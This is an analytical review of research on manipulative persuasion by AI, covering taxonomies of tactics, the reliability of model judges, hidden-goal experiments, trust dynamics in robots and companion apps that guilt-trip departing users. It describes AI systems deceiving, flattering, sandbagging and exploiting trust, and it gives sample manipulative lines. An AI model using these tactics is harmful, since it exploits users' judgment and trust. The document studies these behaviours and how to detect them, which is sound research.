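*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* groups 37 features of AI systems under six mechanisms of persuasion: building trust, seeming human, personalising messages, deceiving, using "manipulative strategies" such as gaslighting and threats, and changing how a choice looks with devices such as anchors, defaults and decoys. Not everything on the list is manipulative. Personalisation, for example, ranks lowest for risk because an adviser can tailor a good argument to the listener as easily as a bad one.

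*CogManip* has a narrower list of 15 strategies, all of which it treats as manipulative. They fall into three groups:

- **Information:** fabrication, faking authority, doubling down on an error, denying facts, obfuscation, and blaming the user's sensitivity for an outside problem.
- **Emotion:** endorsing the user's mistaken views, flattery, false urgency, encouraging dependency, and emotional blackmail.
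- **Strategy:** bluffing, offering bait, feigning agreement with the user's goals, and "strategic sandbagging", which here means hiding an aim behind a show of neutrality.

Most of these techniques are supposed to work through a known bias. Here are four of them, with lines that the bank's assistant might use on the saver with $20,000:

| Technique | Bias it is meant to exploit | Example |
|---|---|---|
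| Default | People tend to stay with a preset option | "I've filled in the form for the managed fund, but you can change it." |
| Framing as a loss | Losses weigh more than equal gains | "Every year you wait costs you $700." |
| Social conformity pressure | People follow the majority | "Most of our customers your age have already moved." |
| False urgency | Fear of missing out crowds out deliberation | "This offer closes on Friday," when it doesn't |

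She would earn the $700 in a year if the fund returned 5% before its 1.5% fee. Only the last line has to be false.

*CogManip* compares 13 models by having each play the assistant in 1,000 four-turn scenarios, with GPT-4o as the user. Every assistant received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o also scored the assistant's use of each manipulation strategy from 0 to 10, for a maximum of 150 per dialogue. Four models averaged above 30: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower, although it is about as capable as these four in general use. The scores describe how models pursue an assigned goal, which may differ from how they treat ordinary users.

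### How far judges agree with people

Researchers usually validate a model judge by having at least two people label the same messages independently. They calculate how often these people agree, correct for agreement expected by chance, and compare the model's labels with theirs. If two careful people can't agree on what counts as a guilt trip, their labels are a poor standard for judging the model.

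A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained annotators labelled the tactic used in 98 messages and disagreed on 44.9% of them. Their alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.47. This implies that random labelling would have produced disagreement on about 85% of the messages. The annotators agreed more closely on whether the assistant was pursuing a hidden incentive than on which tactic it used, with an alpha of 0.80 over 17 conversations for the hidden incentive.

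In the same study, the model judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings. But the reported p-value implies a sample of about 18 conversations, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.82.

*CogManip* reports a more precise but lower figure, a correlation of 0.46 between the judge's scores and those of human annotators. Fourteen annotators scored 1,680 dialogues, with two annotators per dialogue. The researchers call the result strong evidence that the judge is reliable, which seems generous because a correlation of 0.46 means the two sets of scores share only about 21% of their variation. Before calculating it, the researchers also had to put each annotator's scores on a common scale, because some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120 while the judge's were mostly between 20 and 40.

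The worst result comes from a pilot for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a similar chance-corrected scale. Agreement between their labels and a model classifier's was only 0.01 to 0.11, barely better than guessing, and the researchers abandoned the classifier.

A judge's instructions also affect what it finds. *CogManip* told its judge that a single extra empathetic sentence could count as manipulation if the assistant had planned it, and that it should "not give 0 lightly". The judge could check for planning because it received the assistant's private reasoning along with its replies, but an outside auditor would often have only the replies.

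One of the benchmark's own experiments suggests that such a judge can mistake good behaviour for bad. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for dependency and emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its score for strategic sandbagging rose. The researchers suggest that the rise may reflect more cautious wording and not harmful manipulation. A judge meant to detect feigned neutrality may well flag an assistant that is actually neutral.

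### From a technique to an exploited bias

Even if the labels were perfect, an auditor who wanted to call the bank's assistant manipulative would have to infer from the presence of a technique that the assistant exploited a bias. In the bounded-rationality schema, a label describes only the message, m. Exploitation also depends on how the saver responds, H(m), and how the reference reasoner would respond, R(m).

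She may notice the appeal to the majority and ignore it, in which case the assistant tried to exploit a bias and failed. The technique may also give her a good reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* illustrates its "authority" tactic with a claim that leading Harvard researchers found an approach to be the most effective. If they did, a reference reasoner would also take the finding into account. The same list includes "You'll save a lot of money" as an example of framing, but it seems hard to discuss fees without saying something similar.

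An assistant can also exploit a bias without suspicious wording. The reply that mentions only the fund's three best years contains no threat, flattery or deadline. The 2024 taxonomy includes cherry-picking, but a judge would again need the fund's full record to detect it. A large change of belief does not imply that a manipulative technique is hidden in the text, since logic and evidence often persuade people better than emotional appeals do, as the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) also concludes.

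The difficulty is especially clear when a user argues back. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an AI-generated analysis, the model intensified its case with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan's account of the research describes 72 employees, presumably a subset of the 244, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and categorised the persuasive tactics in the replies.

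A good adviser also answers a challenge with more reasons, so the tactics alone don't show that anything went wrong. The consultants' case is worrying because the model sometimes pressed them to accept an incorrect analysis, and someone has to check the analysis to know that. *CogManip* labels this behaviour "doubling down", but only if the user has pointed out the error. Its judge never applied the label in 13,000 dialogues. The newer models may have improved on GPT-4, or the simulated users, who had only four turns, may rarely have caught the assistant's mistakes.

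### Detector scores and changes of belief

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested the link between labels and effects on 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person chose an everyday question to ask GPT-4o, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was "Investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial." They then exchanged five to ten messages with the model and rated the statement again.

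The researchers randomly assigned people to six conditions. The model had a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial hidden incentive, or none, and it either used the person's profile or didn't. Its prompt supplied tactics, drawn at random from a list of 17, only when it had a hidden incentive. The researchers call their taxonomy and dataset PUPPET.

People's ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a hidden harmful incentive, and one might expect a useful detector to pick up some trace of that effect.

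The researchers took prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion, and had GPT-4o apply them to all 1,035 conversations. These are some of the resulting correlations with the size of the belief shift:

| What the detector scored | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Manipulation, by a method built for courtroom dialogue | 0.039 |
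| Truthfulness, from 1 to 5 | 0.004 |
| Mental manipulation, present or absent | −0.022 |
| Any unethical strategy, present or absent | −0.023 |
| Authenticity, from 1 to 5 | −0.049 |

Only the first score, which measures how persuasive the conversation is rather than how manipulative, is statistically significant. It accounts for only about 2% of the variation. This result is consistent with Google DeepMind's policy experiments, where instructions to use manipulative cues made those cues far more common but did not significantly change the outcomes.

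Noisy labels could explain part of the failure. If a detector's score correlates at only 0.5 with the true presence of a tactic, the measured correlation between tactics and belief will be roughly half the real one. But noise at that level can't explain the whole failure. With 1,035 people, the margin of error is about 0.06, so the courtroom method's correlation with belief is unlikely to exceed 0.10 before correcting for noise. Doubling that gives 0.20, which is still weak.

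The choice of outcome may matter more. The researchers compared the detectors with the size of the shift, not its direction. Suppose a saver would move 10 points away from the fund after an honest conversation, but moves 10 points towards it after an appeal to fear. The appeal has changed her final position by 20 points, yet the size of her shift is 10 points in both cases. The harmful incentives did affect which way people moved, so the detectors might perform somewhat better against a measure of direction. But the persuasiveness score did not, as its correlation with the signed shift was only 0.095.

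The researchers then had four language models predict each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this apparently large improvement over the detectors may come from the first rating, which the detectors were not given. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95, so the first rating alone gives some idea of the likely shift.

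The size of the errors gives a more sobering picture. A forecaster who ignored the transcripts and predicted no change for anyone would have missed by 15.7 points on average, since that is how far people moved. Without personal profiles, the models did as follows:

| Model | Correlation with real shift | Average miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
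| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| Always predict no change | None | 15.7 |

Only GPT-4o clearly did better than a forecast of no change. On a measure that penalises large misses more heavily, the models' errors were 20 to 22 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average shift for everyone. Adding people's demographics and personality scores helped DeepSeek-V3.1 somewhat but made little difference to the others. All four are older models, and current ones may predict better.

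Predictions tended to be best when the model had a harmful incentive and a personal profile, with a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o. They were worst when it had a profile and a prosocial incentive, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. The researchers suggest that overt steering is easier to predict. If so, a tool based on these predictions would work least well on subtle influence, where auditors most need help.

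### A hidden goal without a list of tactics

Sellers of manipulative software might not need the lists either. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people make hypothetical decisions with help from GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to cope with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated all four before and after talking with GPT-4o.

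One version of the assistant was neutral. Another had a hidden goal of steering the person to a harmful option. The goal assigned 100 points to one particular harmful option, 50 to either of the others and none to the good option. The last version had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
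|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but its reported effect sizes match the ones here.)

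The hidden goal had an effect size of 0.68 on harmful switches for both kinds of decision, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Adding the strategies had effect sizes of only 0.02 to 0.06, but with about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a change of ten percentage points in either direction. The effect on people's ratings, compared with the neutral assistant, was larger with the strategies in the financial scenarios and smaller in the emotional ones.

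This doesn't show that tactics are useless, because the assistant without the list was still told to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and personality, and to choose a strategy. It may have used much the same tactics anyway, so a good detector might have caught both versions. The experiment does show that someone who wants a manipulative assistant can get one by writing down a goal. An auditor who searched its instructions for words like "guilt" or "urgency" might find nothing.

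The list of strategies also made the assistant's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the version given strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the version given only a goal and none for the neutral version. Even so, most people in every group called their assistant helpful.

### The wrong in the attempt

A defender of detectors can reply that they were never meant to predict effects. If the bank's assistant invents a Friday deadline, it has treated the saver badly even if she ignores it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* supports this view by separating the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. Manipulation wrongs people by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, whether or not their decision turns out badly. The PUPPET researchers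 describe existing detectors as classifiers of language, not predictors of behaviour, but concede that finding deceptive language is valuable in its own right.

Some techniques, such as fabricated data, invented deadlines, threats and gaslighting, are objectionable in almost any advice, and a regulator shouldn't have to find a customer who fell for them. A system's propensity to manipulate should also be judged by what the system does, whether or not it succeeds.

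For other techniques, the reply holds only if the attempt was wrong, which the auditor still needs to show. That depends on the facts and on what the assistant was trying to achieve, and the label records neither. "Most of our customers your age have already moved" may be true, and it may help someone who wonders whether the fund suits people in her position. A default can save her time. Under the taxonomy itself, every conversation has to structure information somehow, and only some ways of doing so are manipulative.

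Detection still depends on some evidence of effects. Under the taxonomy, an output is manipulative if it is likely to influence people, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. A single attempt can meet this definition and still fail. But if a technique has no effect on anyone's judgment across thousands of conversations, it is not "likely" to degrade their decisions, and there is little reason to keep it on the list of manipulative techniques. Whoever writes the list therefore needs evidence that each technique has an effect, though an auditor doesn't need that evidence for every case.

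PUPPET's weak correlations don't show whether individual techniques change beliefs, because most of the detectors combine many techniques in one score. Assigning individual techniques at random and comparing what people believe afterwards would be a better test. PUPPET already used randomly drawn tactics in its prompts, so its data might allow a rough version of this comparison.

*CogManip* reports a correlation of −0.89 between its total manipulation score and users' resistance, but this doesn't show that the score predicts how real people respond. The users were simulated, and the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance in a single reading. A judge that rates an assistant as manipulative may also be more likely to rate the user as having given in. The correlation was also calculated from 65 averages, each covering 200 dialogues, and averaging removes the individual variation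 that makes real people hard to predict.

### What people notice, and what labels change

People might not need a detector if they could recognise the techniques themselves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies in 11 scenarios. One reply in each pair was neutral, and the other contained a "dark pattern", a manipulative or deceptive way of steering the user. An interviewer asked the participants whether anything seemed manipulative or deceptive.

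People's recognition of manipulation varied widely. When a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting by recommending particular products, 91% found it manipulative, compared with 56% for a needlessly long answer and 50% for excessive flattery. People tended to notice replies that broke a clear norm or got in the way of their task, but to miss those that resembled ordinary politeness. Some even liked such replies. In one scenario, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and a participant described the reply as "heart-warming".

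These figures probably overstate what people would notice in daily life. The participants were all between 18 and 29, used chatbots regularly, and saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one. The saver has no second reply to compare. She also asked about funds, so a recommendation of the bank's own fund would look less out of place than an unprompted advertisement for a lamp.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested whether labels can make up for this. Its 488 participants sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden goal, and about half of them used an interface that exposed the agent's tactics. After the agent's third reply, a notice warned these participants that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic,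 with an explanation of which hidden incentive it might serve.

As described earlier, people who saw these disclosures moved far less towards the agent's goal than those who didn't see them. They rated its intentions much lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. They were also less willing to act on its advice, but this difference was smaller.

These people seldom confronted the agent, however. The researchers classified all 1,927 of their messages. People went along with the conversation in 40.5% of them, disputed the content of the advice in 28.4%, and questioned the agent's motives in only 4.6%. Those who went along more often also tended to move further towards the agent's goal, with a correlation of 0.28. This might be because resistance protects people, or because people who already find the advice convincing have no reason to resist.

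The labels in this experiment were better than any a user could get today. Since the classifier had failed in the pilot, the researchers had the agent choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed its choice. A browser extension meant to protect the saver from her bank's assistant wouldn't have access to that kind of information, so it would have to rely on a classifier, with the errors described above.

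The experiment also cannot show that naming the tactics helped, because the interface revealed the hidden incentive too, which is useful even to someone who reasons perfectly. If the saver learned that her bank was pushing its own fund for the commission, she would rightly give its advice less weight, whether or not anyone pointed out the appeal to the majority. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing one group only the tactics and another only the incentive.

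They would also need a group that talked to an honest assistant, with tags on some of its replies. Everyone in the experiment got advice from an agent with a harmful goal, so any increase in distrust counted as protection. A classifier whose tags match people's judgments hardly more often than chance would tag a lot of good advice. If the tags led savers to reject an honest recommendation of the index fund, they could do as much harm as a manipulative assistant.

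## Trust and rapport as states that a system can change

Suppose an assistant honestly recommends an index fund to a saver, and a tag wrongly marks the recommendation as manipulative. The tag may lower her trust in the assistant without changing her opinion of the fund. If it does, she will give less weight to whatever the assistant tells her next. A system can also raise her trust over many turns, without arguing for anything, and use that trust to influence her later.

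*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes trust as accepting vulnerability to what a system does, in the belief that it will keep to some contract. The contract can be unstated, but there must be a risk. Someone with nothing to lose, or who thinks the system can't fail, isn't trusting it in this sense. People can also trust a system to keep one contract but not another. The saver might trust the assistant to state fees correctly but not to choose her investments.

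Rapport is the closeness and mutual understanding that develops between people who talk. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models understand the people in a dialogue, lists trust as a mental state separate from belief. It then merges three usual grounds for trust (ability, benevolence and integrity) into the strength of the rapport. For manipulation, it seems better to treat trust and rapport separately, because a person may love talking to her cousin and still not trust him with her savings.

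Warranted trust matches how reliable and well-intentioned the system is, but trust can also match by luck. A saver who trusts every bank's assistant equally may trust a good one to the right degree, but she would have trusted a bad one just as much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) therefore uses a stricter definition, by which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One test is to make the system less reliable and see whether people trust it less.

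### Trust as a hidden variable

Robotics researchers have put trust into formal models for years, because a robot is little use to someone who keeps stepping in. In Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot clears bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table, and a person decides each time whether to let it continue. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which means that part of the state is hidden and the system has to estimate it:

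- **State:** s = (x, θ). The objects still on the table, x, are visible, but the person's trust, θ, is not.
- **Trust update:** θ′ ~ p(θ′ | θ, e). The new level of trust depends on the old one and on e, how the robot has just performed.
- **The person's choice:** P(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, θ). The person sees what the robot is reaching for, aᴿ, and lets it continue or steps in.
- **The robot's policy:** aᴿ = π(b, x). Here b is the robot's estimate of θ, which it revises after each choice the person makes.

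Trust can be observed only through reliance, and it matters most when a lot is at stake. Suppose a person can let a robot clear a wine glass or step in. Clearing the glass earns 3 points, dropping it loses 9, and stepping in earns nothing. If the person thinks the robot will succeed with probability q, the expected score from letting it continue is V = 3q − 9(1 − q). In the model, the person lets it continue with probability 1/(1 + e^(−V)), which is about 5% at q = 0.5 and 86% at q = 0.9. For a plastic bottle, where success earns 1 point and failure loses nothing, the same increase in q raises the probability only from 62% to 71%.

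The robot's best plan is therefore to earn trust by handling the bottles first and to leave the glass until last. In an online test by Chen and colleagues with 201 people, participants stepped in to save the glass 31% less often when the robot followed this plan than when it didn't account for trust and began with the glass.

In a conversation, e becomes the saver's impression of the last reply, and reliance means taking the assistant's advice. Trust also scales the effect of later messages. A simple way to write this is

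belief after = belief before + θ × k

where k is how far the message would move someone who trusted the assistant completely. A sales pitch with k = 30 moves a saver by 9 points if her trust is 0.3 and by 24 if it is 0.8. Simulated users without a variable like θ miss this difference.

### Excuses that preserve trust

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, estimated the update from data. In a simulated hospital, people either sent a robot to deliver medicine or steered it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, and after each failure it displayed an explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial such as "I didn't make a mistake." The researchers then fitted a model in which trust is either high or low:

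| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| It failed and denied fault | 0.88 | 0 |
| It failed and explained briefly | 0.83 | 0 |
| It failed and explained at length | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| It failed, apologised and promised to do better | 0.67 | 0.04 |

People with high trust sent the robot on every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones, compared with 51% and 46% for people with low trust. The effect of the robot's choice of excuse compounds over repeated failures. If someone starts with high trust and the robot fails three times in a row, the chance that their trust is still high is 0.88³, or 68%, with denials and 0.67³, or 30%, with apologies. The study analysed only 16 people, with 60 deliveries each, so the exact probabilities are uncertain.

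None of these excuses made the robot better at delivering medicine, and people seem to have relied on it too much under the scoring rule. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. At a success rate of 75%, sending the robot earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, so people who steered it themselves would have scored higher, though with more effort. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time for sending it to earn as much as steering it.

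A system that maximised trust would deny every failure whenever trust was high, even when the denial was false. To deserve trust, it would have to tell people that it fails a quarter of the time, and they would then rely on it less. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that hide the truth.

Chen and colleagues found a similar conflict in a simulation where the robot had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. A robot that maximised points first checked how much the person trusted it. If the person trusted it too much, it fumbled the bottles on purpose so that they would step in when it reached for the glass. A robot that maximised trust reached for the glass first, when a failure would reduce trust the least. With this robot, the team scored −1.65 on average, compared with −1.36 with the robot that maximised points.

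Fumbling on purpose is also deceptive, even if it helps the person. A reward for gaining trust can sometimes prevent manipulation. The robot in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) plans as if people who distrust it will do the opposite of what it recommends, and it learns to exploit this when trust is low, but adding such a reward can remove the behaviour. So neither maximising trust nor ignoring it is safe in general, and a designer would do better to reward a close match between trust and reliability.

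### Five honest turns

Suppose the saver's trust in the bank's assistant starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 with each honest answer, up to 0.8. The assistant's reward for recommending the bank's fund is 10 times her trust, because she is more likely to buy if she trusts the assistant. It gets a reward of 3 if it recommends the fund immediately and 8 if it first answers five questions honestly. Training that counts only the reward for the next reply doesn't reinforce waiting, but training that counts rewards over the whole conversation does.

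Each of the five answers would pass a message-by-message test because it is true and useful and contains no guilt trips or false deadlines. An honest assistant might have given the same answers word for word. The policy as a whole fails because the assistant gives good advice only until the saver trusts it enough for bad advice to work.

An auditor could test for this by varying how much savers trust the assistant at the start. If savers who start with a trust level of 0.8 get the sales pitch immediately, while those who start at 0.3 get it after five good answers, trust determines the timing. An honest adviser's timing would depend on what the adviser still needed to know about the saver's finances.

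Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract helps explain the saver's mistake. The assistant has earned her trust as a source of facts about fees, but she extends this trust to a recommendation that earns the bank a commission. The five answers are little evidence of how the assistant behaves when a commission is at stake. Building trust early isn't wrong in itself. The table-clearing robot also began where little was at stake, and it could in fact carry the glass. In the trust game, both the selfish adversary and the fair one began by repaying generously.

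A system can find such a strategy without being told to deceive. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a person and a robot setting a table together. Both want plates on it, but each would rather the other carried them. The robot can easily carry two at a time. If the person knew this, the robot would carry all four plates, and the robot would score 2.4 and the person 4. Instead, the robot brings one plate and stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches two more, which raises the robot's score to 2.8 and cuts the person's to 2.

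This trick works on a person who assumes that the robot isn't trying to influence them. It also works on a perfectly rational person who knows that the robot might be, if they start with no idea how hard carrying is for the robot. It doesn't work on the rational person if they start out fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot, so the trick depends on imperfect reasoning only in that case.

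### Warmth and reliance

Companies can make a chatbot warmer without making its advice any better, so it matters whether people rely more on a warm one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the high end, it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a friend's interest in the user. At the low end, it was cold and formal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or political ones.

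The table gives average effects in points out of 100. "Reliance" here combines wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice and using its information.

| | Relationship-seeking model, compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics, compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
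| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

People relied slightly more on the relationship-seeking model, although they found it no more helpful. The topic made a larger difference to reliance than the model's manner, and this gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People may have had more reason to return to a conversation about their own problems than to one about policy. Whatever the reason, a company could increase reliance just by steering the conversation towards someone's private life.

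People's attachment also lasted longer than their enjoyment. They found the relationship-seeking model more engaging, but this advantage shrank from about 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness when conversations ended was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking model, and it grew over the month. For 23% of people, this sadness rose while their liking for the chatbot fell. The relationship-seeking model produced an estimated one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to it. The pattern resembles the response to the moreish content described earlier, which people keep consuming while getting less out of it, but it is a statistical profile and not a diagnosis of addiction.

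The effects were strongest at a moderate setting and weaker at the most effusive one. The median model released in 2025 was already about halfway to that moderate setting.

Evidence suggests that warmer chatbots give worse advice, so warmth is not a good reason to rely on one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3.1, on real conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer. They then tested the models with questions on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

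Models trained to sound warm gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Three models trained in the same way to sound cold did about as well as the originals or better, so further training alone doesn't explain the result. Most of the warm models still did well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

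These models are older, and another way of adding warmth might not reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues also didn't measure whether people trusted the warm models more, and Kirk and colleagues didn't report how accurate their models were. But if both results hold for the same chatbot, warmth makes people rely on it more while making it less accurate, especially for people who are sad.

### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

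Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers have a direct interest in users' attachment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o hold 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps and end each one by saying goodbye. Five of the apps replied manipulatively 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so such replies aren't an unavoidable result of building a companion.

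The researchers then tried the replies on 1,161 people, who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before the experimenters told them to say goodbye. These are some of the results:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
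| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |

Curiosity and anger accounted for much of the increase, while enjoyment and guilt did not. Among people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. The experimenters had chosen when the conversation ended, so these people may have been in less of a hurry than someone who had to be somewhere else.

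In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. Curiosity and ordinary manners seem to be enough for it to work. The experiment doesn't show what months of attachment to the companion would add, particularly to the appeals to guilt, because the conversations differed by only ten minutes.

The most effective reply also gave users the least reason to quit. In a last experiment, people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The "one more thing" reply scored 43 out of 100, close to the 46 for a neutral farewell, while the reply that pretended to grab the user scored 74. A company that tracked users quitting would remove the pretended grab and keep the "one more thing" reply.

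### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Goodbyes are only one occasion for this kind of influence. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, use that name for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. They describe seven:

| Pattern | What it exploits | Example |
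|---|---|---|
| Baiting | The wish to settle a quarrel | A companion accuses the user of not really loving it |
| Isolating | The wish for closeness | It tells a user that parents ruin the fun |
| Manufacturing intimacy | The closeness that comes from sharing secrets | It treats an ordinary remark as a brave confession |
| Endless coaxing | The habit of keeping a conversation going | It ends every answer with another offer |
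| Soliciting care | Empathy | It begs the user not to abandon it |
| Excessive validation | The wish to feel understood | It praises a habit of giving up easily |
| Gaslighting | Trust in authority and in close relationships | It casts doubt on a user's need for medication |

The examples come from people in romantic relationships with chatbots, the chat histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's own conversations on Character.ai. They show that these patterns occur, but not how often.

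Like the bounded-rationality schema, the definition requires both an exploited tendency and a result that favours the system over the user. But as with other lists of techniques, the examples don't always show both. For example, an offer to suggest another potato recipe may be endless coaxing, or the user may want the recipe.

### Whether rapport is a bias, a cue or a good

Hiniker and colleagues call the tendencies in their table "relational biases". There is a case for this term, since people say polite goodbyes to chatbots, which don't need them. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial also relied more on a friendlier model even though they found it no more helpful. If rapport is a bias, any advice that works because of rapport exploits a weakness.

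Rapport with a person is often a reasonable cue to good will. Warmth takes time and attention, and people who don't care about us tend not to bother. Suppose that 80% of well-meaning advisers are warm, compared with 40% of self-serving ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. A client who meets a warm adviser should then be 67% confident that the adviser means well. But any developer can make a chatbot warm with little effort. If 80% of both well-meaning and self-serving chatbots are warm, the client should stay at 50%. Someone who still moves to 67% is applying a rule that works for human advisers to a case where it doesn't. A reference reasoner would do the same unless it knew how companies make chatbots friendly.

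Rapport may also be good in itself. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's company isn't necessarily making a mistake, any more than someone who enjoys a novel. Hiniker and colleagues point out that the tendencies they call biases are also how people build the relationships they value most, and that a therapy chatbot may work better if the user feels a connection to it. On this view, a measure that penalised every increase in rapport would count ordinary friendliness as harm.

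The four-week trial gives this view only limited support. Relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health over the month. People who discussed emotional topics had marginally worse emotional health at the end than those who discussed politics. But four weeks is short, and people can value company that doesn't improve their score on a loneliness scale.

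These answers are compatible if we separate the uses of rapport. For someone who wants company, rapport is part of what they came for, and the main worry is a system that makes it hard to leave. For someone who wants advice, rapport is weak evidence that the advice is good, and a system that cultivates it to sell a fund exploits the saver's mistake of giving that evidence too much weight. A formal model would then need two hidden variables, one for how much the saver likes the assistant and one for how far she relies on its advice. An increase in reliance is suspicious when it is caused by an increase in liking.

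### Measuring trust separately from belief

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Chen and colleagues used a four-question survey. Mangalindan and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 after every delivery, and these ratings broadly agreed with the trust that their model inferred from people's choices. But ratings don't always match how much people rely on a robot. People intervened less with the table-clearing robot that built trust on the bottles than with the robot it was compared to, but average trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the two.

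Yadav and colleagues found that most of the 14 language models they tested were good at inferring speakers' mental states from a dialogue but struggled to infer trust.

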